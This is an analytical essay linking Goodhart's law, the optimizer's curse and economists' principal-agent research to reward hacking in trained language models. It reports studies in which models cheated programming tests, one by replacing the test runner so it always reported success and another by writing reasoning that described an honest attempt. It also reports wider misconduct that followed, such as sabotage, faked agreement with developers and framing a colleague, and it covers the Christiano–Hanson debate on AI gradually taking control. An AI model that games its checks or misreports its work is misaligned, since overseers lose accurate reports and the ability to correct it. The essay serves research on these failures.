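Economists call this effect in auctions the *winner's curse*. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a reference page on AI safety, gives the example of an item worth $10 to every bidder. Each bids $10 plus a random error with a standard deviation of $2, so each bid is right on average. But the highest of five bids averages $12.33, so the winner overpays.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, extended the point to anyone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect a disappointment of 0.85. If the true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the decision-maker finds the best option 73 per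 cent of the time. (The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007); the original paper had 0.22.)

The idea predates *The Optimizer's Curse*, which cites a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on competitive bidding and a 1974 note by Brown on bias in revenue estimates for capital projects. The economists Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018) apply the same reasoning to policymakers who adopt whichever treatment has the best estimated effect.

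### The best of 1,000 candidates

Let P = V + error, where V and the error are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone scores several candidates and picks the one with the highest P.

| Candidates | Average winning P | Average V of the winner | Average V of the truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

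Half of the winning score is error, because V and the error vary equally. Picking the highest score still helps, since a candidate picked at random would have an average V of 0. Arbital credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with observing that in the normal case the highest-scoring candidate remains the best choice, even though its score overstates V.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a rule for normally distributed errors. The winner's true lead over the average candidate is its measured lead times the share of the variance in scores that comes from V. If the error's standard deviation is 2, that share is a fifth. With 1,000 candidates, the winning score then rises to 7.2, but only 1.4 of it is V.

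Selection can't improve an AI system if none of the available changes are improvements. Suppose a system tests changes to itself and keeps any that raise its score, but every change actually makes it one point worse. If the test's error has a standard deviation of one point, about 16 per cent of the changes will pass, with an average measured gain of about 0.5 points.

### Goodhart's Curse

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name *Goodhart's Curse* for what happens when a powerful AI system maximises a proxy that its designers hoped would match their values. Even if the proxy is right on average, the system will tend to find options whose proxy scores are too high. This can happen even if the system isn't hostile and doesn't know what its designers wanted. Yudkowsky expects the problem to grow as systems become more capable, because they search more options and find smaller flaws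 in the proxy.

Arbital illustrates the danger of uneven errors with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The errors are all normally distributed, as in the previous example, but now the worst actions have the largest errors. Choosing the action with the highest estimate means choosing one of the harmful five about 90 per cent of the time. On average, the chosen action has an estimate of about $99 but is worth −$17, whereas an action picked at random would be worth −$5.

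Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards the value of a typical option, and moving unreliable estimates further. Suppose the decision-maker knows how reliable each estimate is and that options are typically worth −$5, give or take $15. An unreliable estimate of $99 then shrinks to about −$3, while a reliable estimate of $10 hardly changes. Arbital objects that this assumes the decision-maker is right about typical values and reliability. A wide enough search will find options for which those assumptions are wrong.

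When all the estimates are equally reliable, the adjustment removes the disappointment but doesn't change the ranking. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds something similar for language model leaderboards, where correcting the winning score reduces its inflation but near-tied models remain hard to rank.

Someone could also score the winner again. In the example with 1,000 candidates, a second score would average 2.3, the winner's true V, if its error were independent of the first. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) finds that when researchers choose policies with one statistical model and evaluate them with another, spurious gains can survive even if the second model uses separate data from a randomised trial.

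### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse is one of four mechanisms that Garrabrant listed in 2017 and defined more fully with David Manheim. A basketball club that judges players by height could run into all of them:

- *Regressional:* selection picks up error along with the target. The club drafts the tallest players and misses better ones who are shorter.
- *Extremal:* the usual relation fails at extreme scores. The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk.
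- *Causal:* someone raises the measure by a route that bypasses the target. The club puts its players in high heels.
- *Adversarial:* someone with different aims responds to the measure. Players lie about their height.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the regressional and extremal variants require only selection. The causal variant requires the person using the measure to intervene, and the adversarial variant requires someone else to act.

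Economists had already modelled most of this. The work on auctions and capital projects covers the regressional variant, and the Lucas critique explains how an intervention can change the relation it relies on. Principal-agent models cover much of the adversarial variant. In the cobra effect, people supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's measure, and a bonus changes a worker's aims in the same way. The extremal variant has the weakest counterpart, because in the linear models of Baker and Gibbons each action changes V and P at constant rates.

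*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of the extremal variant in a language model. The model can give three answers, with true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Suppose the starting model gives them 60, 39 and 1 per cent of the time. The correlation between score and value is 0.93, because the worst answer is rare. With a KL penalty weight, β, of 0.02, training raises the average value from 0.78 to 0.88, mainly by removing the middle answer. But at a β of 0.005 the average falls to 0.66. At 0.002 it falls to 0.40, because the model gives the worst answer almost every time.

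### Errors with heavy tails

Arbital acknowledges that nobody had written out convincing conditions for Goodhart's Curse. Later papers found that much depends on the *tails* of V and the error, or how quickly extreme values become rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study P = V + error as selection on P becomes stricter. All but one of their theorems assume that the error is independent of V. (They write G for V and M for P.)

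When V and the error are both normally distributed, V keeps rising, but P becomes a poor guide to differences among the top candidates. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the correlation between P and V is 0.71 across the whole population and about 0.25 within the top 0.1 per cent.

A distribution with a *heavy tail* produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution does. Suppose V is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table compares exponential errors, which average 0.1, with errors that follow a power law, where the chance of an error above x is (0.1/x)^2.5 for any x over 0.1.

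| Share selected | Average V, exponential errors | Average V, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Top 11% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top 1 in 200 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Top 1 in 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Top 1 in 90,000 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

To pass a cutoff of 1.5, a candidate with a V of 1 needs an error of 0.5, and one with a V of 0 needs an error of 1.5. With exponential errors, the better candidate is about 22,000 times as likely to pass, and the ratio is the same at any higher cutoff. With power-law errors, the better candidate is only 16 times as likely to pass. If the cutoff rises to 10, the two candidates need errors of 9 and 10, and with power-law errors the better one is only 1.3 times as likely to pass. Almost everyone who passes at that cutoff has a very large error, so passing is weak evidence of a high V.

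The result of selection depends on how the tails of V and the error compare. If both follow power laws and V has the heavier tail, a very high score usually means a very high V, so selection works well.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on selection when errors have heavy tails. If the correlation between P and V is 0.9, they advise against selecting a group smaller than about the top half. That is too cautious for the power-law column, where the correlation is 0.89 but V rises until the selected group is only about the top tenth.

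They call the effect *weak* when the correlation among top candidates falls to about zero, and *strong* when it becomes negative. The power-law column is strong by this definition, although V never falls below the average for unselected candidates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines the terms by what happens to V. The effect is *benign* if the correlation vanishes but V still approaches its maximum, weak if V stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if V falls to its minimum. By these definitions, the power-law column is weak.

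### Errors that depend on the target

Independence means that bad candidates are no more likely than good ones to have large errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption in two cases.

In one case, V and the error are jointly normal and may be correlated. As long as V varies more than the error, V rises with P on average. If the error varies more, a strong enough negative correlation between them would make V fall as P rises. But P and V would then be negatively correlated from the start, so the problem would be visible in past records.

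In the other, more worrying case, V is exponential with an average of 1, and the error has a heavy tail and tends to be larger when V is smaller. Stricter selection drives V towards zero, its minimum. With one choice of parameters, candidates scoring above 10 have an average V of about 0.14, and those scoring above 20 have an average of about 0.003. Heavier tails slow the fall in this example, the reverse of the pattern under independence. This single constructed example proves that the strong case is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

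Selection can even make V fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this for a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V. The error's tail is heaviest where V is lowest, which a check of averages and variances would not reveal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has shown before. The designers' measure underestimated this drift. Among 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the system, the correlation between the measure and the target was 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the target, while the best version scored 56,539 on the target. They call the simulation suggestive, not compelling evidence about real systems.

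### Why a KL penalty may not help

A KL penalty is supposed to keep a language model close to its starting behaviour, where the reward model is more reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can fail if the starting model's rewards have a heavy tail, which they define as one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the starting model is arbitrarily close to zero.

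Such a model behaves normally almost all the time and very rarely gives an answer with an enormous score. Suppose the chance that the starting model's answer scores above t is 1/t³, so it scores above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A new model that scores above 1,000 in 1 per cent of its answers raises average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 from the starting model. If it instead scores above a million once in 100,000 answers, the gain is still about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. With a light tail, where the chance of scoring above t is e^(−t), a gain of 10 requires a divergence of about 10 at either frequency.

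This result doesn't require the error to be independent of V. If V has a light tail, a model this close to the starting one must have nearly the same average V. "Catastrophic" here means only that V ends up no better than before training.

The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing, which could still allow V to rise. They add that a bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents this failure, although capping rewards can cause another. A stock-trading system with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

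They also prove that V grows without limit as designers relax the penalty if V and the error are independent, both have light tails, and V has no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail. In one of their examples, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. The average V is then 0.74 among the top 37 per cent of scores but only 0.31 among the top 3 per cent. Kwa and colleagues state that this average tends to 0 under extreme selection. The correct limit is 1, because candidates with a V close to 1 need the smallest errors to pass, but in either case V no longer grows without limit.

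They examined two openly available reward models to see which case applies in practice. One scored 16,000 answers from a language model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35. So the penalty would have worked well against that text, though they couldn't search every possible answer. They suspect that dependence between error and V, not heavy tails, explains why other researchers have seen true performance fall in experiments with reward models.

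Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go much further and argue that under strong optimisation, the strong case "plausibly represents the default". They reason that developers cannot show that the errors in their systems meet the conditions for a better outcome. That is a good reason for caution, but the theorems only establish what follows from each kind of error, not which kind is most common.

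### Finding high scores and inventing them

An economist could accept these results but object that they leave out the Sears mechanics. Selection explains why the winner of a contest disappoints, but not why the mechanics began selling unneeded repairs. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* similarly objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Majka and El-Mhamdi say their analysis includes no adversarial player.

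Scores can also be too high without selection. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, every applicant inflates the information they supply, so the scores would be too high even if the lender accepted everyone.

Repeating a measurement can help distinguish luck from gaming. A lucky mechanic's sales will probably fall next month, while a mechanic who has learned to sell unneeded brakes will probably have another good month. Repetition is less useful with a reward model, which normally gives the same answer the same score each time, so designers need a different judge to find its errors.

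The economist's objection is weaker for training. An owner who promotes a mechanic chooses from a fixed list, whereas a language model in training keeps producing new answers, and each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have already moved towards high scores. An answer that the starting model would give once in a billion attempts can therefore become common. Repeated selection can produce behaviour that nobody saw beforehand, even if the model never infers how it is scored.

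Apart from the effects of selection, a sufficiently capable model might manipulate the reward model on purpose. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did not expect their experiments to capture this, because their models were not capable enough to do it. They warned that their results might not hold for systems that are.

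## Whether a trained model is an agent in the economists' sense

Economists assume that an agent has preferences before anyone offers him a contract, and that he responds by doing whatever best serves them. A language model in training does not read a contract or receive pay. Some results about distorted incentives depend on features that training lacks, but others barely depend on there being an agent.

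### Effort, pay and risk

A KL penalty can play the mathematical role of effort cost, even though a model doesn't get tired. Suppose a model's two actions are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and training can shift their averages. The KL divergence from the starting model is then half the sum of the squared shifts, which is Gibbons's formula for the cost of effort. If the measure P is a₁ + 3a₂ and the penalty weight β is 2, training shifts the averages to 0.5 and 1.5. A worker with a bonus of 0.5 on the same measure chose those same efforts. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

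Gibbons's account of which actions a measure encourages also applies to a trained model, but his formula for the best bonus does not. The formula weighs V against effort that the employer has to pay for, and moving away from the starting model does not in itself burden anyone.

Effort substitution occurs only if tasks compete for something limited. A model's tasks compete when a single answer has to serve both, for instance when it must be accurate and readable within 200 words. Tasks that come up in separate answers may not compete, and practice at one may improve the other. By giving the model a fixed budget of effort, Wang and Huang assume that its tasks compete, but they do not demonstrate it.

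Baker's mechanic knows something about each car that his employer doesn't. Similarly, a model's answer depends on the question, so training can produce gaming only on the questions where gaming raises the reward, even if the designer has never read them. Designers can see more than most employers because they can rerun any question and read the reasoning that many models write before answering, but that reasoning can be misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 UK AI Security Institute study by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reports on openly available models trained on programming problems with tests that were easy to cheat. One model trained with a KL penalty learned to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt.

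A salary persuades an agent to accept a job. Training has no equivalent, because a model can't refuse to be trained, and adding ten points to every score doesn't change which answers score highest.

Training doesn't normally involve risk aversion. The usual methods aim for the highest average reward, so random error in the scores slows learning but doesn't change which behaviour is best.

An employer's bonus rate applies to every sale, but in training the incentive can weaken by itself. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used a common method that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If two of four answers pass the tests and score 1, while the others score 0, the passing answers are 0.5 above average and training reinforces them. If all four pass, none is above average, so training reinforces none of them. Their models practically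 stopped changing once nearly every answer cheated successfully.

| Result | What it requires | Does training supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A noisier measure should carry a weaker bonus | An agent who dislikes risk | Not normally |
| The best bonus balances the target against effort | A principal who pays for effort | No, apart from computing costs |
| Rewarding one task draws effort from others | A limit that the tasks share | Sometimes |
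| A measure encourages the actions that raise it most | A rising cost for each action | Yes, with a KL penalty |
| Omitted attributes fall to their minimum | A shared resource and full optimisation | Only if training goes far enough |
| The highest score is inflated | Noisy scores and several candidates | Yes |

Holmström and Milgrom's home contractor result holds without risk aversion, but only if the contractor's hours are perfectly interchangeable between tasks. A model's behaviours are not interchangeable in this way under a KL penalty, so a small reward for one behaviour should cause only slight neglect of the others.

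### Hanson, Christiano and agency rents

*Agency rents* are the extra money an agent earns, beyond the amount needed to hire him, because neither the principal nor rival agents can see everything he knows and does. The economist Robin Hanson used the idea in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, to challenge a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

In Christiano's scenario, machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure over short periods, and those goals gradually come to determine society's direction. Companies profit by manipulating consumers, and police forces reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. Systems that seek influence do well by whatever standard people set, and eventually people lose control.

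Hanson took this to mean that agency problems would grow so fast with AI's capabilities that people would end up worse off. He thought it more plausible that the losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity. For example, if an agent who creates $100 of value keeps $10 in rent, one who creates $200 might keep $20, and the principal's share would rise from $90 to $180. According to Hanson, economists have found that agency problems get worse when actions are better hidden, outcomes are noisier or agents can coordinate more easily, but not that they get worse when agents are smarter, other things being equal. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest rents. Hanson added that a twelve-year-old monarch would not obviously be worse off with more capable ministers. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI is radically different needs to argue for it.

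Christiano replied that he expected only ordinary rents. AI systems could collectively become rich from them, much as a rising country gains influence while making its trading partners richer. People would have a smaller share of influence over the future but would be worse off in absolute terms only if there was a conflict. The two men therefore disagreed more about what might happen once AI systems had the rents than about how large the rents would be.

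Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the dispute in 2020, after consulting both men and several economists. They concluded that the principal-agent literature doesn't contradict Christiano's scenario but has little bearing on it, since economists study the rents an agent can extract and not what the agent later does with the money. They thought new economic models could help to estimate these rents. Rents might be higher for more complex tasks, which are harder to monitor, but competition might lower them because developers can easily copy an AI system.

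Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a system achieves its goal in a catastrophic way that nobody foresaw. Economists' findings of modest losses offer little reassurance about this scenario, because nearly all their models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. This limits her losses, because she can predict what the agent will do and won't offer a contract that leaves her worse off on average than no contract. She can't protect herself this way against an action she doesn't know exists.

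The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it would be easy to write down a model in which the agent can take actions the principal doesn't know about. For example, a principal who rewards lower carbon dioxide emissions may end up rewarding a chemical reaction that lowers them by killing everyone, because she doesn't know the reaction is possible. Garrett suggested that economists had given the case little attention because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's, so the literature contains little evidence about agents who are much cleverer than the people they work for.

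Hanson objected that people can criticise the assumptions of any theory, and that simple models such as supply and demand are useful even though their conclusions follow directly from their assumptions. He thought those who considered unawareness important should build models of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have since built something close to such a model, with a principal who can't list everything she cares about and whose losses may be unlimited. But those losses come from omissions in the proxy, not from the system's superior intelligence, so the model doesn't settle whether smarter agents are more dangerous in themselves.

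Small rents don't guarantee small losses either. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the principal sets the salary just high enough for the agent to accept, so the agent earns no rent, but a badly chosen bonus can still make his work worthless. Hanson distinguished this kind of loss from rents, calling it "agency failure", but expected it to grow in proportion to the activity too.

### Behaving as if maximising

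Economists can describe a mechanic as maximising utility if he behaves as if he did, without claiming that he solves equations. They could describe a language model the same way without attributing desires to it. Decision theorists have given this approach a formal basis by proving *representation theorems*, which state that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules behaves as if maximising some utility function. One such rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

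The weakness of this defence is that it doesn't specify which function a trained model behaves as if it were maximising. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), points out that the rules don't restrict which outcomes the function ranks highly. A system could obey them all and still kill everyone. The defence can't predict anything until the function is specified, and the obvious candidate is reward.

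Yudelson and Ivanov provide some evidence on whether trained models are agents in the economists' sense in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied programming tasks with scoring that the models could game, and both learned to game it. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, and in some cases it replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. After training, both models also gamed unfamiliar tasks more often. But in a maze task where they could have found the reward function in the computer's files and exploited it, the models often hardly searched. The exploit worked on the few occasions when a model found the function.

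An agent set on maximising reward would have looked harder. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a "toolkit" of tricks and a slight tendency to use them, rather than a general drive for reward. They add that their training may have been too short, and that a small penalty for long answers may have discouraged exploration. The length penalty resembles effort cost more closely than the KL penalty does.

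The result illustrates the main objection to the "as if" defence, which is that training shapes a *policy* (a rule for producing behaviour) instead of giving incentives to an agent that already exists. A worker can respond to a new bonus the day he hears about it, even by doing something he has never tried, but training can reinforce only what the model has already produced. The outcome therefore depends a lot on what the starting model happens to try. Yudelson and Ivanov's models found their first tricks fairly easily, but the researchers write that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting its Claude models to find any without help.

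The difference also matters after the reward ends. If an employer abolishes a bonus, employees no longer have a reason to pursue it. A model's reward ends when training does, but the released model keeps the behaviour it has learned.

### Training that changes more than the rewarded behaviour

The standard economic models also assume that preferences are fixed, so a bonus changes what the mechanic does but not what he cares about. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, suggests that this assumption may fail badly for trained models.

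In the study, researchers gave models information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in their instructions or through extra training on invented documents. They then trained the models on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, where cheating earned reward. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in all the study's tests of other conduct, for example by cooperating with malicious users, committing sabotage and faking agreement with their developers' aims.

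Three measures reduced the wider misconduct: preventing the cheating, giving the models varied safety training, and changing how the training instructions described the cheating. The last, called *inoculation prompting*, presents the unwanted behaviour as acceptable. As Jose and Stastny describe the result, the models still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misconduct. The tests rewarded the same cheating with or without these instructions, so the reward alone can't explain the difference in later behaviour.

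Attempts to reproduce the study have had mixed results:

- Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. After learning to cheat, the model scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misconduct in five training runs. When the instructions said that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", its scores were similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.
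- Golechha and colleagues trained four models. Among the worst runs in which the instructions described the tricks, average misconduct was only 4.0 to 6.4 per cent. Much of it came from a test in which the model could frame a colleague in order to expand its own role. A small model that had learned about the tricks from invented documents did this 65 per cent of the time.
- Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no wider misconduct. They had given their models no information about the tricks, which may explain part of the difference.

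The invented documents can't be the whole explanation, because Jose and Stastny found misconduct without them. Yudelson and Ivanov's models weren't immune either, since both misbehaved widely after training on examples of bad conduct. Rewarding gaming can therefore lead to wider misconduct but doesn't always, and nobody has established what makes it likely.

The evidence on reframing is mostly encouraging. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, entirely on answers that cheated by writing in the expected results. With two of the four prompt wordings tried, the model then solved more problems correctly than before training. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, however, an instruction to cheat produced the highest average rate of misconduct. They agreed with a commenter that the low rates and wide margins of error made this result hard to interpret.

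Reframing may also hide misbehavior instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with inoculation prompts passed standard tests but misbehaved when a question contained wording similar to the training instructions, sometimes even when that wording had the opposite meaning. The effect was usually weaker, but still present, when they trained a model on its own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning.

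A model's statements about cheating don't reliably predict how training will change its behaviour. Jose and Stastny trained a version of Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, higher than the version not trained on the documents. An economist who treated the model's stated approval as a fixed preference would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

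### Fines at day-care centres

Economists have their own evidence that an incentive can change people's motives. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness stayed high.

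Parents may have felt obliged to arrive on time until the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. But fixed preferences could also produce this result. Parents may have been unsure how seriously the centre took lateness and inferred from the small fine that the consequences would be mild. Removing the fine would not make them forget this. Gneezy and Rustichini discuss both explanations.

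In both the day-care and AI studies, the effect of an incentive seems to depend on the payoff and on what people or models learn about the act. A fine can make lateness seem acceptable, and an inoculation prompt does the same for cheating. However, the fine increased the lateness it was meant to discourage, while the prompt left the cheating in place but stopped it from spreading to other conduct. Gneezy and Rustichini measured only lateness, so their study doesn't show whether parents became less considerate in other ways, which would be the nearest equivalent of Anthropic's result.

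### Whether proxies are the fault

Neth's main argument doesn't depend on whether a trained model has preferences or is an agent at all. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, he considers any process that changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible and asks when this leaves people worse off.

In his example, V is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and the proxy is x alone. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20. Maximising the proxy raises x to about 4.25 and reduces y to zero. If both started at 3, V falls from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, V rises from 4 to 4.25, although it could have reached 6.64.

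Neth objects to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness condition because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. He instead proposes *Actual Balance*, which holds if some attribute that the proxy omits starts above its minimum, and every achievable outcome with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting point. In the example, this condition holds when both attributes start at 3 but not when they start at 2.

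If Actual Balance holds, fully maximising the proxy must turn out worse than doing nothing, because it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. This follows almost immediately from the condition, so the hard part is establishing whether the condition holds in a particular case. We also can't tell from this result how soon the harm begins.

Neth therefore objects to maximising a fixed proxy without limit, not to using proxies. A university department that starts counting publications may produce better research for a while, but it does harm if it keeps pushing the number up after its researchers have begun to publish variations of the same paper.

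## How much distortion appears in schools, hospitals and firms

Organisations usually reward a measure because they can't easily observe the target, which makes the distortion hard to observe too. To estimate its size, a researcher needs a second measure of the target that doesn't affect anyone's pay, such as an extra exam or a secret inspection. Economists have done this in several schools, public agencies and firms. In some, most of the apparent gain was spurious, while in others nearly all of it seems to have been real.

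### Exam results in Kenya and Chicago

In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools in western Kenya if their pupils did well in government exams. The charity had picked these schools at random from a list of schools in need of help, and Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, compared them with 50 others from the list. The prizes, which included suits and tea sets, were worth 21 to 43 per cent of a teacher's monthly salary. All the teachers of grades 4 to 8 in a school won or lost together.

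By the second year, the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others on the formula that decided the prizes. About two-thirds of this gain came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. The formula counted absent pupils as scoring 15 out of 100 in six subjects and zero in the seventh, an average of about 13, so that teachers would not profit by pushing weak pupils out of school. Pupils who sat the exams averaged 38, so each extra candidate added about 25 points, or two standard deviations. The share of pupils who sat the exams was 7 percentage points higher in the prize schools, which raised their average by 0.14 standard deviations, and better marks added about 0.08.

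If the goal is learning, getting more pupils to sit the exam is gaming. The dropout rate didn't change, so the extra candidates would have been in school anyway.

The better marks don't seem to reflect much broader learning either. The charity set its own exam, which carried no prizes, and in the second year the prize schools did no better on it than the others. Their pupils did relatively well on multiple-choice questions, where coaching helps, compared with fill-in-the-blank questions. Headteachers reported more test-preparation sessions, but teachers were absent as often as in the other schools and set no more homework, although three-quarters of those interviewed claimed to set more. The gain on the prize formula disappeared the year after the prizes stopped.

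The pupils may still have learned something extra. The estimate for the unrewarded exam is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.14 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.11, and the difference between the two exams isn't statistically significant. None of the unrewarded outcomes got measurably worse, so there is no sign that effort shifted away from them.

Glewwe and colleagues discuss a similar scheme in India that raised scores even in subjects that earned no reward and on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding. One explanation they consider is that small, shared prizes encourage teachers to find easy ways to raise scores, while large rewards for individual teachers may make it worthwhile to teach differently. If so, a weaker bonus would not always mean less distortion.

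Teachers at one of the Kenyan prize schools colluded with exam monitors to help pupils cheat. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, checked more than 35,000 classes in Chicago's public schools for two signs of cheating by staff: scores that jumped one year and hardly grew the next, and improbable patterns of answers, such as a block of identical answers to hard questions. The two signs are almost unrelated in honest classes, so they estimated the amount of cheating from how often the two appeared together. They concluded that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classes each year.

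In 2002, the city let them retest more than 100 classes under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table shows average gains since the previous year's exam, in test points.

| Classes | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Maths, first test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected of cheating | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
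| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | – | 16.9 | – |

Reading scores fell by more than an average year's progress in the suspected classes, but by only 2.3 points in a randomly chosen group. Classes with large gains but ordinary answers kept most or all of their gains, which suggests Jacob and Levitt could tell good teaching from cheating.

The effect on the city's average was much smaller. Jacob and Levitt estimate that cheating affected at most about 2 per cent of classes on any one test. If each of those classes gained 16 false points, the city's average gain would be too high by only about 0.3 points. But their method misses much moderate cheating. When they simulated cheating by altering three answers for a quarter of the students in a class, they detected it only 4 per cent of the time. Even with six altered answers for half the students, they detected less than 60 per cent of cases.

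From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. It also began holding back pupils in certain grades who scored too low. In a class one standard deviation below average, the two policies together raised the chance that a teacher cheated on a test by about 1.1 percentage points, roughly equal to the average rate over the whole period, but they made no significant difference in a class one standard deviation above average. Teachers cheated most for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, who needed only a modest increase in their scores to reach the norm.

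Teachers were also less likely to cheat when cheating was harder. Those with two grades in one room, who had to give two different tests, were 65 per cent less likely to cheat. Those who supervised their own pupils' exam were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat.

Some schools changed which pupils' scores counted. Glewwe and colleagues cite later work by Jacob, who found that Chicago's policy raised scores, especially in the skills the exam tested, but that some schools put more pupils into special education. The official figures left out many of those pupils' scores. This selection of cases can raise a school's average without improving anyone's performance.

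### Job-training agencies that chose their cases

Agencies under the Job Training Partnership Act, an American programme for disadvantaged workers, could choose whom they trained and when they reported the results. The state judged an agency partly by how many of its trainees had jobs when they "graduated", which happened when the agency closed the case and could be some time after the training ended.

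Suppose a training agency needs 60 per cent of its graduates to have jobs. A hundred people have finished their training, and 55 of them are working. If the agency closes every case this year, it reports 55 per cent and fails. If it keeps ten of the jobless people on its books until next year, it reports 55 out of 90, or 61 per cent, and passes, although nobody has learned more or found a job as a result.

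Although the ten people will appear in the figures eventually, the agencies' gaming can still do harm if it takes time and other resources away from productive work. Courty and Marschke (2004) tested for this in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* and found that the gaming harmed the programme's true goal.

*A General Test of Gaming*, by the same economists, proposes a way to detect gaming that can't be observed directly. They estimated the correlation between a performance measure and the organisation's true goal before and after the measure began to affect rewards. If the correlation falls, they infer that agents are gaming the measure. Data from a public organisation fitted the prediction that it would fall. This is close to a direct test of Goodhart's law, but the correlation can also fall for other reasons. If a common standard leads every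 agency to report a similar success rate, noise will make up a larger share of the differences between the rates, which can weaken the correlation even if every agency reports honestly.

Agencies could also favour applicants who were likely to find work anyway, which economists call *cream skimming*. Suppose training would raise one applicant's chance of getting a job from 80 to 85 per cent, and another's from 20 to 50 per cent. The second applicant would gain six times as much from training, but an agency that wants a high success rate will take the first.

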